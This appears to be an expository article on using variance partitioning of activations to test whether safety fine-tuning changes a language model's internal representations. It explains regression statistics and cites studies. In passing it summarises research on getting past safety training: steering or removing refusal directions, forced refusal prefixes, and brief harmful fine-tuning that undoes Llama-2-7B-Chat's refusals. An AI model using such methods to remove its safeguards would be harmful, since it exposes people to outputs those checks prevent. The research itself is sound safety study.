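# Variance partitioning between prompt factors as a test of whether safety fine-tuning changes a language model's internal representations

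## Safety fine-tuning, internal representations and the inference under test

Variance partitioning is a statistical technique that divides the variance several predictors explain together into a part unique to each predictor and parts that they share. Neuroscientists use it to compare rival accounts of what drives a brain response, but it works on any measured quantity, including the numbers inside a language model. Developers fine-tune language models to decline harmful requests. Some researchers suspect that this training changes what a model writes but leaves its internal processing mostly unchanged. If variance partitioning could measure how strongly the harmfulness of a request shapes a model's internal state, comparing the results from before and after fine-tuning might show whether they are right.

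### Models, activations and explained variance

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples or on ratings of its answers. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this work that aims to make the model decline harmful requests and behave acceptably. The base model is the network before the fine-tuning in question, and the tuned model is the network after it. Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat are a much-studied pair, but they differ in more than safety because the Chat version also learned to hold a conversation in the same round of training.

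The running example is a set of a few hundred requests that vary in topic and in harmfulness. "How do I open my own front door without the key?" is harmless, but replacing "my own" with "my neighbour's" turns it into a request for help with a burglary. The same swap turns a question about getting back into an email account into one about breaking into somebody else's. Topic and harmfulness are prompt factors, meaning properties of the prompt that the experimenter varies. The design is crossed because every topic comes in both a harmless and a harmful version. XSTest is a similar existing collection, with 250 benign but sensitive prompts and 200 unsafe prompts that contrast with them. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used it in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* to check their models for excessive refusal.

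When a model processes one of these requests, it passes every token through a series of layers, around 32 in a typical open model with eight billion parameters. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers for each token, combines it with information from earlier tokens, and outputs a new vector, called an activation. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, each activation holds 4,096 numbers. Researchers often record the activation at the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request and is about to produce the first word of its answer. Recording this activation for 300 requests at one layer gives a table with 300 rows and 4,096 columns.

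A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a property of the prompt from the model's activations. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the usual method of freezing the model, taking the activation at the final prompt token from one fixed layer, and fitting a logistic regression, which converts a sum of the numbers, with learned weights, into a probability. A probe's score means little unless it comes from prompts that the probe did not train on. Frank (2026) demonstrated this in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* with 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive in China. The probe fitted the labels of its training data perfectly, even after Frank shuffled them at random, because 4,096 numbers per prompt are enough to split 48 prompts in any way. On held-out prompts, accuracy was about 50%, which is chance, with the shuffled labels, and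 between 73% and 100% across eight models with the true labels.

Explained variance runs in the opposite direction. Here a regression predicts the activations from the prompt factors, and the quantity of interest is how much of the spread among the activations the prediction captures:

R² = 1 − (variance left over after the prediction) / (total variance)

An R² of 0.30 for topic and harmfulness together means the two labels account for 30% of the variance. The other 70% comes from wording, length and whatever else differs between requests. A factor's unique share is the amount by which R² falls when the regression leaves out that factor.

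A probe can separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly even when harmfulness explains only a small share of the variance in the activations. Suppose that the total variance at some layer is 100, of which topic accounts for 40 and harmfulness for 1, and that the remaining 59 is spread evenly over 4,096 directions. Along the one direction in which harmful and harmless requests differ, the two groups lie 2 units apart with a standard deviation of only about 0.12 within each, so a probe would almost never confuse them.

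### Four things that "the representations changed" can mean

A researcher who writes that fine-tuning changed a model's representations may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The arrangement of the activations may have changed. Harmful requests that used to lie close to harmless ones on the same topic may now lie farther from them, or the whole cloud of points may have stretched in some direction. Different measures of arrangement are insensitive to different changes. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares two sets of activations on a scale from 0 to 1. Its value stays the same if one set is rotated or scaled uniformly, because neither operation changes the points' positions relative to one another.

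A separate claim is that fine-tuning changed which information is easy to read from the activations, for instance with a linear probe. The claim has to be about ease, because everything in the prompt remains recoverable in principle. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, map different inputs to different activations when these are real numbers of unlimited precision. A probe can also detect differences between prompts in layers where CKA shows little change. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, gave 17 fine-tuned models various system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's request) and counted a layer as altered if its CKA against a run without instructions fell below 0.95. Instructions to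 adopt a persona altered about half of the layers on average, and safety instructions altered about 7%, yet probes could tell the categories of instruction apart at every layer. Usama and Chang varied the prompt and not the training, so their result does not show how safety fine-tuning affects either measure.

Later layers may also use a piece of information differently even though it is as easy to read as before. Frank calls this routing, and infers it when an intervention changes a model's responses while a probe still detects the concept. In an example from Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined a user's request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe for harmful requests gave the prompt a score of 0.998, and a second probe, which predicts whether the coming answer will be unsafe, gave it 0.069. Both scores were right, because the request was harmful and the model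 refused it. Safety fine-tuning could in principle produce the low second score without changing the high first one.

Lastly, safety fine-tuning may change only the final choice of words. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) produced a nearly pure case of such a change in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, identified the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most on harmful prompts (such as "I", "cannot" and "provide"), and added a constant to those tokens' scores in the base model at every generation step. The share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the same boost to 50 random tokens gave 35.0%. The method changes no weights and adds the same constant for every prompt, so if the altered model treats harmful and harmless requests differently, the difference must come from activations that the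 base model already computes.

### Why "only the outputs changed" is rarely true

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights, usually in many layers, rather than adding constants to its output scores from outside. Its effect therefore cannot be confined to the words the model produces.

At the end of the stack, the model multiplies its final activation h (after any last normalisation step) by an output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, or logits:

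logits = W × h

The softmax, a fixed function, turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. If fine-tuning leaves W unchanged, and the base and tuned models compute the same h from the same text, they produce the same logits and the same probabilities. So if W is unchanged and the two models give different probabilities for the same text, their h must differ.

Fine-tuning often leaves W unchanged. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B through adapters, small trainable additions that they attached only to the attention projections (the matrices that control how tokens draw on one another). As graded by GPT-4o, the base model refused 224 of 520 harmful requests, a version trained on one fixed refusal sentence refused 315, and a version trained on refusals specific to each request refused 352. The adapters could not change W, so the final activations must have changed. Linear probes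 still separated harmful from benign prompts with about 99.7% accuracy in all three models, at early, middle and final layers. The arrangement therefore changed, but by this measure the readable information did not. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the measure is weak. The harmful and benign prompts came from different datasets, so a probe could succeed by detecting differences in topic or phrasing. An accuracy of 99.7% also leaves almost no room for fine-tuning to improve it.

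When training does update W, the difference in logits splits exactly into two pieces. With b for base and t for tuned,

W_t h_t − W_b h_b = W_b (h_t − h_b) + (W_t − W_b) h_t

and only the second piece belongs to the matrix. (In some small models W doubles as the table of input vectors, and then even a change to W alters what every layer receives.) "Only the outputs changed" is literally true only if the first piece is zero.

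All this holds for two models that read the same text. A model reads its own answer as it writes, so once the tuned model has begun with "I cannot" and the base model with "Sure", their later activations would differ even if their weights were identical. Recording at the last token of the prompt avoids the problem, and it is a good place to look for another reason: the final activation at that token is what yields the first word of the answer. Much about the answer is indeed settled by then. Li and colleagues' probe for unsafe answers, which reads one layer at the last prompt token, reached an AUROC of 0.973 among harmful requests alone on Llama. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one.)

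The argument about W does not establish how large the change in h is or at which layer it begins. It is consistent with a small change in the last layer and with a reorganisation that starts in the third. For nearly every real case of safety fine-tuning, the useful question is which layers changed and what content changed in them.

### Three hard cases

Three hypothetical kinds of safety fine-tuning test the four claims. The first changes only the output matrix. The second adds a mechanism in the late layers that turns recognised harm into a refusal. The third deletes the harmful knowledge. The table assumes that both models receive the same text.

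| Case | Arrangement changed? | Readable information changed? | Later layers use it differently? | Only the words changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output matrix retrained | No, in no layer | No | No, only the matrix does | Yes |
| Late refusal switch | In the late layers | Harmfulness: no. Coming refusal: yes | Yes | No |
| Harmful knowledge deleted | Where the model held the knowledge | The facts: yes. Harmfulness: perhaps not | Not necessarily | No |

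Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze every layer of base Llama-2-7B and trained only W to imitate the word probabilities of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Harmful compliance on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 0.66 to 0.00, the same as the Chat model's. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 0.037 to 0.140, well short of the Chat model's 0.230, but enough to show that the model was not simply refusing everything. Because the same W applies to every prompt, the base model's final activations must already have distinguished the prompts it refused from the mathematics problems it solved. The experiment shows that changing W alone can match the effect of safety fine-tuning on AdvBench, but Meta's own training may have produced the same refusals in another way.

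The difficulty with the late switch is that harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together. Refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones are known to form separate clusters in a model's activations, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues note in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that the clusters might reflect harmfulness, refusal or both. They separated the two by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without reversing their internal judgement of harm. If fine-tuning strengthened only the link from the harmfulness direction to the refusal direction, the request about the neighbour's door would look the same as before in the middle layers and different near the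 end, so the researcher's conclusion about whether the representations changed would depend on which layer the table came from.

A claim that safety fine-tuning deletes information must specify what the information is about. A model that had lost all knowledge of lock-picking could still recognise a question about a neighbour's door as a request for help with a crime, and a probe for harmfulness might score as well as before. The model might also answer fluently but wrongly instead of refusing. Frank's experiments suggest that training of this broad kind more often reroutes knowledge than deletes it. He removed the direction for political sensitivity from the activations of four models that evaded questions on topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Three of them then gave accurate facts, so those facts had not been deleted. The fourth invented wrong events in 72% of cases, which Frank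 attributes to the facts and the censorship sharing a direction in that model. Applying his result to safety fine-tuning is an extrapolation, because he studied political censorship, and in three of the developers' models he compared, the directions for political sensitivity and for safety were almost unrelated.

### Where the suspicion came from

The idea that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially predates most of this work on activations. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 well-chosen examples, and people judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (their term for later training) teaches it which formats to use with people. The hypothesis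 was about helpfulness far more than safety. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, and the model responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety alignment in particular can be shallow, meaning that it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. In their simplest experiment, they forced every answer from base Llama-2-7B to open with "I apologize, but I cannot". Without any training, this cut the rate of harmful answers to a set of harmful instructions from 68.6% to 2.1%. They also fed base and tuned models the same harmful answers and found that the models' token probabilities diverged mostly on the first few tokens. They showed the practical risk by attacking Llama-2-7B-Chat. Six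 steps of training on harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Qi and colleagues measured probabilities, and their phrase "a few tokens deep" refers to position in the answer, not to layers of the network. A change that appears only in the first word of the answer could originate in any layer. By the argument about the output matrix W, the change must at least reach the final activation at that position unless W itself changed.

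Later work has refined both ideas. Vergara-Browne and colleagues observe that the superficial alignment hypothesis never had a precise definition, and restate it in terms of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance with access to the pretrained model. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that training concentrates on the opening words because a base model already continues a refusal predictably once it has begun, which leaves little error to correct in the later words. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) finds that models relearn safe behaviour faster the second time, even after other training has eroded the visible behaviour, which suggests that some effect of the first round remains. How far into the answer safety training takes effect also depends on the training method.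 In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), suppression of unsafe words at positions 20 to 100 of the answer scored 9.0 on the paper's scale with a staged form of training, compared with 3.3 with standard preference training.

Some evidence also suggests that a model can still recognize harm at points in an answer where it no longer refuses. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at various points in a harmful answer, and found that the activations at the marker separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the answer had gone. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that studies of selected models fit the shallow view but do not establish that later training affects only style.

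### The inference

A researcher can compute a variance share at every layer, so it can show where in the network a change lies, which output probabilities cannot. It can also rise or fall by degrees, whereas probe accuracy is often so close to 100% in both models that it cannot show a difference between them. The proposal to use variance shares as a test of safety fine-tuning rests on four premises.

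1. An experimenter can vary prompt factors, such as harmfulness and topic, and give the same prompts to the base model and the tuned model.
2. For each model, regression can estimate the unique share of activation variance that belongs to each factor.
3. If the unique share of the safety factor (in the running example, harmfulness) is larger in the tuned model than in the base model, then safety fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations.
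4. If that share is no larger in the tuned model, then safety fine-tuning changed only the model's outputs.

These premises would imply that a single comparison of unique shares, before and after safety fine-tuning, can show whether the tuning changed the model's internal representations or only what it writes. Suppose that in the requests about doors and email accounts, harmfulness uniquely explains 2% of the variance at a middle layer of the base model. If it uniquely explains 6% in the tuned model, then by premise 3 the representations changed. If it still explains 2% but the tuned model refuses to help with the neighbour's door, then by premise 4 only the outputs changed.

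## Unique and shared variance in regression

The 2% and 6% in that example are unique shares, and each is the difference between the R² values of two regressions. They need careful interpretation because a predictor's unique share depends on which other predictors are in the regression and how strongly it correlates with them.

### Two predictors

For example, the outcome in a regression could be the value of one of the 4,096 numbers in an activation, measured across 300 requests. A crude harm score, which counts words such as "steal" and "break" in each request, might predict this value, and so might the length of the request. Longer requests contain more words of every kind, so the two measurements are correlated.

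The method needs three regressions: one on the harm score alone (H), one on length alone (L), and one on both. If each predictor explains something of its own and the two also explain something in common, then

R²(H) = unique(H) + shared
R²(L) = unique(L) + shared
R²(H,L) = unique(H) + unique(L) + shared

Solving these three equations gives the formulas of variance partitioning:

unique(H) = R²(H,L) − R²(L)
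unique(L) = R²(H,L) − R²(H)
shared = R²(H) + R²(L) − R²(H,L)

*Partitioning shared variance among predictors*, a post on the user forum of the brain-imaging software AFNI, derives them this way from a drawing of two overlapping circles. The derivation assumes that explained variance adds up as areas do, but the formulas return three numbers even when it doesn't.

For standardised variables (rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1), the R² of a single predictor is its squared correlation with the outcome. With r_H and r_L for the two correlations with the outcome and r_HL for the correlation between the predictors, the R² of both together is

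R²(H,L) = (r_H² + r_L² − 2 r_H r_L r_HL) / (1 − r_HL²)

Suppose the harm score correlates at 0.6 with the outcome, length correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, and the two correlate at 0.5 with each other. Alone, the harm score explains 0.36 of the variance in the outcome and length explains 0.25. Together they explain (0.36 + 0.25 − 0.30) / 0.75 = 0.413, which is less than the sum of 0.61. Dropping the harm score from the regression lowers the explained variance by 0.163, and dropping length lowers it by 0.053. The remaining 0.197 of the 0.413 is shared.

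Researchers used to enter the predictors one at a time and credit each with the resulting rise in R². If the harm score is entered first, it gets 0.36 and length gets 0.053. If length is entered first, it gets 0.25 and the harm score gets 0.163. The shared 0.197 goes to whichever predictor the researcher enters first. Variance partitioning avoids this arbitrary choice by reporting the shared variance separately.

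The next table keeps the correlations with the outcome at 0.6 and 0.5 and changes only the correlation between the predictors.

| Correlation between predictors | R² of both | Unique to harm score | Unique to length | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.610 | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.413 | 0.163 | 0.053 | 0.197 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.008 | 0.242 |
| 0.99 | 0.804 | 0.554 | 0.444 | −0.194 |

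When the predictors are uncorrelated, as in a crossed design with equal numbers of requests in every cell, they share no explained variance and the order of entry makes no difference. At a correlation of 0.9, length has almost no unique share, although it still explains a quarter of the variance by itself. At 0.99, both unique shares are larger than at zero correlation, and the shared part is negative.

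The same subtraction works for a whole activation. A researcher runs the regressions on each of the 4,096 columns, adds up the explained sums of squares across columns, and divides by the total sum of squares. Columns with a larger spread then count for more, unless the researcher rescales them first.

### Three predictors and more

A third predictor C creates seven parts: three unique, three shared by exactly two predictors, and one shared by all three. Their formulas follow the same pattern, for example:

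unique(A) = R²(A,B,C) − R²(B,C)
shared by A and B only = R²(A,C) + R²(B,C) − R²(C) − R²(A,B,C)
shared by all three = R²(A) + R²(B) + R²(C) − R²(A,B) − R²(A,C) − R²(B,C) + R²(A,B,C)

The statistician Alexander Mood gave a rule in 1971 that produces the formula for any part. Write (1 − a) for each predictor that the part involves and a plain letter for each predictor that it does not, multiply everything together with a minus sign in front, and expand. For the part that A and B share without C,

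−(1 − a)(1 − b)c = −c + ac + bc − abc

Replacing each product by the R² of the regression on those predictors gives the second formula above. (For the part common to all predictors, the expansion also yields a −1, which drops out.)

Partitioning variance among k predictors gives 2^k − 1 parts, one for each non-empty combination of predictors, and requires the same number of regressions. Four predictors give 15 parts and ten give 1,023. Researchers reduce this number by treating a group of columns as one predictor set. For example, a topic factor with 50 topics takes 49 columns of zeros and ones in the regression but counts as one set in the partition.

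Suppose the researcher in the example adds a score for how urgent each request sounds. It correlates at 0.3 with the outcome, 0.3 with the harm score and 0.4 with length. R² barely moves, from 0.413 to 0.417, but the partition becomes:

| Part | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Harm score only | 0.155 |
| Length only | 0.041 |
| Urgency only | 0.003 |
| Harm score and length | 0.131 |
| Harm score and urgency | 0.008 |
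| Length and urgency | 0.012 |
| All three | 0.066 |

Before urgency was added, the unique share of the harm score was 0.163, and 0.008 of that now counts as shared with urgency. The old shared part of 0.197 has split into 0.131 and 0.066. "Unique" therefore means unique among the predictors the researcher included. A unique share for harmfulness could still belong to an unmeasured property of the requests.

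### Industry, schools and ecology

The method has several names because people in different fields developed it separately. In the earliest account, *A Development of Multiple Regression for the Analysis of Routine Data*, Newton and Spurrell (1967) broke the result of a regression into quantities they called elements. They wanted to choose variables for predicting a result or for explaining an operation in terms of useful parameters, and they paid particular attention to "secondary elements", which correspond to shared variance. Their companion paper, *Examples of the Use of Elements for Clarifying Regression Analyses*, applied the method to two industrial studies. *Commonality Analysis* (2001), an introduction for educational researchers, lists "elements analysis" and "components analysis" as other names for it.

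In education, the method grew out of an argument about the Coleman report, a 1966 survey of American schools for the US Office of Education. James Coleman and his colleagues wanted to know how much schools affect achievement after accounting for family background. Pupils from richer families tend to go to better-equipped schools, and an analysis that enters background first attributes all the variance the two share to background. Mood and George Mayeske used commonality analysis on the same data to measure this shared variance separately. It was large, and Mayeske and his colleagues reported in 1969 that little of the schools' influence could be separated from their pupils' social background.

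Ecologists developed the same calculation to deal with spatial data. Neighbouring sites have similar soil and similar species, so soil and species can be correlated even if soil has no effect on which species live there. *Partialling out the Spatial Component of Ecological Variation* (Borcard, Legendre and Drapeau, 1992) divides the variation in species abundance into four parts: purely environmental, purely spatial, shared by environment and space, and unexplained. The outcome in that analysis is a table with a row for each site and a column for each species, which has the same form as a table of activations with a row for each request.

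### A small unique part and a large effect

The Coleman report also drew one of the clearest criticisms of explained variance as a measure of importance. In 1968 two economists, Cain and Watts, in *Problems in Making Policy Inferences from the Coleman Report*, worked out what the unique share of a predictor measures. In the notation used here, their result is

unique(i) = β_i² × (1 − R_i²)

where β_i is the predictor's standardised coefficient in the full regression, meaning the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. R_i² is the R² from a regression of that predictor on all the other predictors. The unique share is thus the squared effect, discounted by how well the other predictors can stand in for this one.

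Correlation between predictors can greatly reduce their unique shares even when their effects stay the same. Suppose the harm score and length each have a coefficient of 0.4. If they are uncorrelated, each has a unique share of 0.16. At a correlation of 0.9 the unique share is 0.030, and at 0.99 it is 0.003, while the R² of both together rises from 0.32 to 0.64. A unique share can also move in the opposite direction from the coefficient. In the earlier table, as the correlation between predictors goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the coefficient of the harm score rises from 0.47 to 0.79 but its unique share falls from 0.163 to 0.118. The coefficient of length goes from 0.27 to −0.21, but this change of sign is not visible in the unique share, which depends on the square of the coefficient.

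Cain and Watts suspected that the measure was popular because people confused statistical with practical significance. The F statistic, which tests whether a coefficient differs from zero, is the unique share multiplied by (n − k − 1) / (1 − R²), for n observations and k predictors. With 300 requests, length's unique share of 0.008 in the third row of the table gives an F of about 4, just past the usual 5% threshold. With 3,000 requests, the same share gives an F of about 40. F is larger because there is more evidence that the effect exists, not because the effect is larger.

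They did not recommend standardised coefficients in general either. They advised using a model with a theoretical justification and expressing each effect in units that bear on the decision at hand, such as the gain in achievement from spending a given sum on each policy. A study of activations involves no spending decision, but a natural unit in the running example is the distance the activation moves when "my own" becomes "my neighbour's".

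Elazar Pedhazur made a related objection in *Multiple Regression in Behavioral Research*, for decades a standard textbook. According to the online text *Advanced Statistics*, he held that the rise in R² when a variable enters the regression is not a valid measure of its relative importance, though the procedure is fine for studying a variable's effect while controlling for others.

The criticism is most damaging when a researcher ranks predictors within one regression, for instance by claiming that topic has a larger effect on a model's activations than harmfulness. It has less force against a comparison between a base model and a tuned model. Both models receive the same requests, so R_i² is the same for both, the discount cancels, and the ratio of the two unique shares equals the ratio of the squared standardised coefficients. If the unique share of harmfulness rose from 2% to 6%, its standardised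 effect would have grown by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Harmfulness may still not move the activations any further than before, because standardising divides by the spread of the outcome, which fine-tuning can change.

A low unique share is also a poor guide to how well a predictor does by itself. Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements…*, trained neural networks to predict what a person's eyes will land on next in a photograph. They then tested how well these and many other networks could account for differences between the brain's responses to 515 scenes. The other networks explained little or no variance in the higher visual cortex beyond what the best network explained. This is good evidence that they capture little in this region that the best network misses. They may still be good models of the region, because a network can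 explain a good deal alone and add nothing to a stronger network that explains the same differences.

### Suppression and negative shared variance

Suppose the harm score and length are still correlated at 0.5, but length is now uncorrelated with the outcome. The harm score alone still explains 0.36 of the variance in the outcome, and length alone explains none. Together they explain 0.36 / 0.75 = 0.48. The unique share is 0.48 for the harm score and 0.12 for length, and the shared part is 0.36 + 0 − 0.48 = −0.12.

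The harm score counts alarming words, so some requests score high only because they are long. Length is uncorrelated with the outcome but correlated with this error in the harm score. The regression gives the harm score a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of −0.4, which subtracts part of the error. Statisticians call this suppression, because length suppresses irrelevant variation in the harm score.

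Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen (2025), in *Variance explained by different model components does not behave like a Venn diagram*, give an extreme case. If each variable is drawn as an arrow of length 1, a predictor's R² is the squared length of the outcome's projection onto that predictor's arrow. The outcome points east, one predictor points north-east, and the other points north. The north-east predictor alone has an R² of 0.5, and the north predictor alone has an R² of 0. But a combination of the two can point exactly east, so together they explain all of the outcome's variance. The shared variance is the sum of the separate R² values minus the joint R², which is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5.

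Suppression occurs in half of all possible combinations of correlations among two predictors and an outcome, as Xiang and colleagues calculate. It need not be that common in practice, because real data do not sample the possible correlations evenly. Measures of schooling and family advantage mostly correlate positively with one another and with achievement. When all three correlations are positive, the shared part is negative only if the correlation between the predictors exceeds

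2 r_H r_L / (r_H² + r_L²)

When the two predictors have correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with the outcome, that threshold is 0.984, which two distinct measurements will seldom reach. When the correlations are 0.6 and 0.1, it is only 0.32. Suppression can therefore realistically occur when one predictor is much weaker than the other, and harmfulness could easily be much weaker than topic.

At exactly the threshold, the shared part is zero, so the two predictors' separate R² values add up to the joint R². Xiang and colleagues show that, contrary to another common assumption, the predictors can still be correlated in this case. They construct an example in which the predictors' separate predictions of the outcome are correlated too.

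The shared part is therefore better read as a balance between redundancy in the predictors, which raises it, and the gain from using them together, which lowers it. A value near zero may mean that neither is present or that the two cancel. The shared part does not measure how much information the predictors have in common. The harm score and length correlate at 0.5 in both the first example and the suppression example, but the shared part is 0.197 in the first and −0.12 in the second, only because the outcome differs.

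Overlapping circles cannot represent suppression. In the suppression example, the overlap would need a negative area, and the part of the harm score's circle outside the overlap (0.48) would be larger than the whole circle (0.36). *Visualizing Multiple Regression* makes a reasonable case for the Venn diagram as a teaching aid, since it shows at a glance why the R² of two predictors can be less than the sum of their separate values. Xiang and colleagues propose the drawing with arrows as a replacement. The predictors span a flat plane, the joint R² is the squared length of the outcome's projection onto that plane, and the separate R² values are the squared lengths of its projections onto the two arrows. If the arrows are at right angles, the separate values add up to the joint one by Pythagoras' theorem. Otherwise, their sum can be larger or smaller than the joint R².

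### Dividing the shared part equally

Some researchers prefer a single figure for each predictor. To get one, they usually average the increase in R² from adding the predictor over every order in which the predictors could enter the regression. Statisticians call these averages LMG values, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who described the method in 1980. They are also Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members.

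Two predictors can enter the regression in only two orders. In the first example, the harm score adds 0.36 when it enters first and 0.163 when it enters second, an average of 0.262. Length averages 0.152. The two averages add up to the full 0.413, and each equals the predictor's unique share plus half of the shared part. With more predictors, the rule splits each shared part equally among the predictors that share it. The rule also avoids negative shares. In the suppression example, the harm score gets 0.42 and length gets 0.06, each including half of the shared −0.12.

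The equal split is an assumption that cannot be tested with the data. Suppose the activation responds only to harmfulness, and length predicts the activation only because harmful requests in this collection tend to be longer. The whole shared part would then belong to harmfulness, and an equal split would wrongly attribute half of it to length. If the activation responded only to length, the R² values would be the same, but the equal split would wrongly attribute half of the shared part to harmfulness.

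Equal division also makes a predictor's score depend on how many near-duplicates it has. If a researcher includes the harm score twice under two names, each copy gets half of its 0.36, though the model and the requests haven't changed. Variance partitioning makes the duplication easier to see, because both unique shares fall to zero and the full 0.36 appears as shared. This is a reason to report the parts separately in a test of safety fine-tuning. A Shapley value for harmfulness could rise because either its unique share or its shared part grew, and the proposed inference uses only the unique share.

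### Many predictors and held-out data

The calculations so far treated R² as known exactly, but in practice a researcher estimates it from a limited number of requests, and the ordinary estimate is too high. Least squares finds the coefficients that fit the sample best, so adding a predictor never lowers R² in the data used for fitting, and even a predictor made of random numbers will raise it. With n requests and p predictors of pure noise, the expected R² is p / (n − 1), which is 0.33 for 300 requests and 100 predictors.

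This inflation distorts every part of the partition. Suppose a harm score explains 0.36 of the variance and is compared with a set of 100 random columns. On average, the random columns will explain 0.33 alone, and the two together will explain 0.57. The random columns then have a computed unique share of 0.21, and 0.12 of the variance is "shared" between them and the harm score. The harm score's unique share drops from 0.36 to 0.24. Factors with many levels have an advantage for the same reason. Even if neither topic nor harmfulness had any effect, a topic factor with 49 columns would explain about 16% of the variance across 300 requests, while a harmfulness factor with one column would explain about 0.3%.

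Ecologists met this problem early because their predictor sets differ so much in size. Peres-Neto, Legendre and colleagues (2006), in *Variation Partitioning of Species Data Matrices*, recommended computing every part from adjusted R²:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

For the 100 random columns, the adjustment lowers the expected R² from 0.33 to zero. It stops working when there are as many predictors as observations, because the ordinary R² is then 1 whatever the predictors are.

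The more general remedy is to fit the regression on some of the requests and calculate R² on others. Cross-validation repeats this so that every request serves once as test data. A regression raises held-out R² only by capturing patterns that recur in new requests. Held-out R² can be negative, which means that the regression predicts worse than the average would. Xiang and colleagues point out that adding a predictor can therefore lower R², which gives that predictor a negative unique share. Suppression can make the shared part negative even with unlimited data, but it cannot make a unique share negative, so a negative unique share always reflects overfitting or chance.

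Testing on held-out data does not correct the unique share when a regression overfits badly. If the researcher fits the 100 random columns to 300 requests by ordinary least squares, their R² on new requests is about −0.5, and the R² of the columns and the harm score together is about 0.03. The difference gives the harm score a unique share of about 0.54, which is 1.5 times the 0.36 it actually explains. The error comes from the smaller regression, on the random columns alone, which predicts so poorly that adding almost any useful predictor would raise R² a lot. A unique share is credible only if both regressions predict about as well as their predictors allow, so studies with thousands of predictors use ridge regression, a variant of least squares that shrinks the coefficients toward zero.

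## Variance partitioning in encoding models of the brain

Since at least 2015, neuroscientists have applied variance partitioning to encoding models, which are regressions that predict a brain response from features of what a person is seeing or hearing. These models have dozens, and often thousands, of predictors. This work is the nearest precedent for partitioning the variance in a language model's activations, and it has exposed several problems that do not appear in examples with two or three predictors.

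### The procedure

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records changes in blood oxygen in thousands of voxels, blocks of brain tissue a few millimetres wide. In *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual*, LeBel, Jain and Huth (2021) followed the usual steps to find out which aspects of language drive responses in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and best known for its role in movement.

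1. Present stimuli. Five people listened to 26 autobiographical stories, each 10 to 15 minutes long, while the scanner took an image every two seconds. They also heard one extra story in every session, and the researchers averaged the responses to it.
2. Compute feature sets. The researchers turned each story into five sets of numbers: 256 for sound frequencies, 22 for movements of the mouth and throat, 17 for parts of speech, 985 for the meanings of single words, and 768 from a middle layer of the language model GPT, which depend on the preceding words too. Blood oxygen lags behind neural activity, so every feature entered the regression at four delays.
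3. Fit a regression. For each voxel and each feature set, ridge regression learned a weight for every feature from the 26 stories.
4. Predict held-out responses. The fitted weights gave a prediction for the extra story. Its squared correlation with the measured response estimates the explained variance.
5. Fit joint models on combined feature sets and score them in the same way.
6. Subtract these scores from one another to get the unique and shared parts.

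LeBel and colleagues found that features of meaning account for almost everything the models could predict in the cerebellum.

The fourth step works only if the held-out responses are independent of the training data. Brain images taken a few seconds apart resemble one another whatever the person is reading, so a random split puts near-copies of the training data into the test data. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, using recordings of people reading short passages. They built a feature set with no linguistic content, encoding only which images came from the same passage and how close together they were. With a random split, it predicted the responses better than activations from GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the ranking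 of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed. Across layers, scores under the two splits correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

### Banded ridge regression

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + α × (sum of squared weights)

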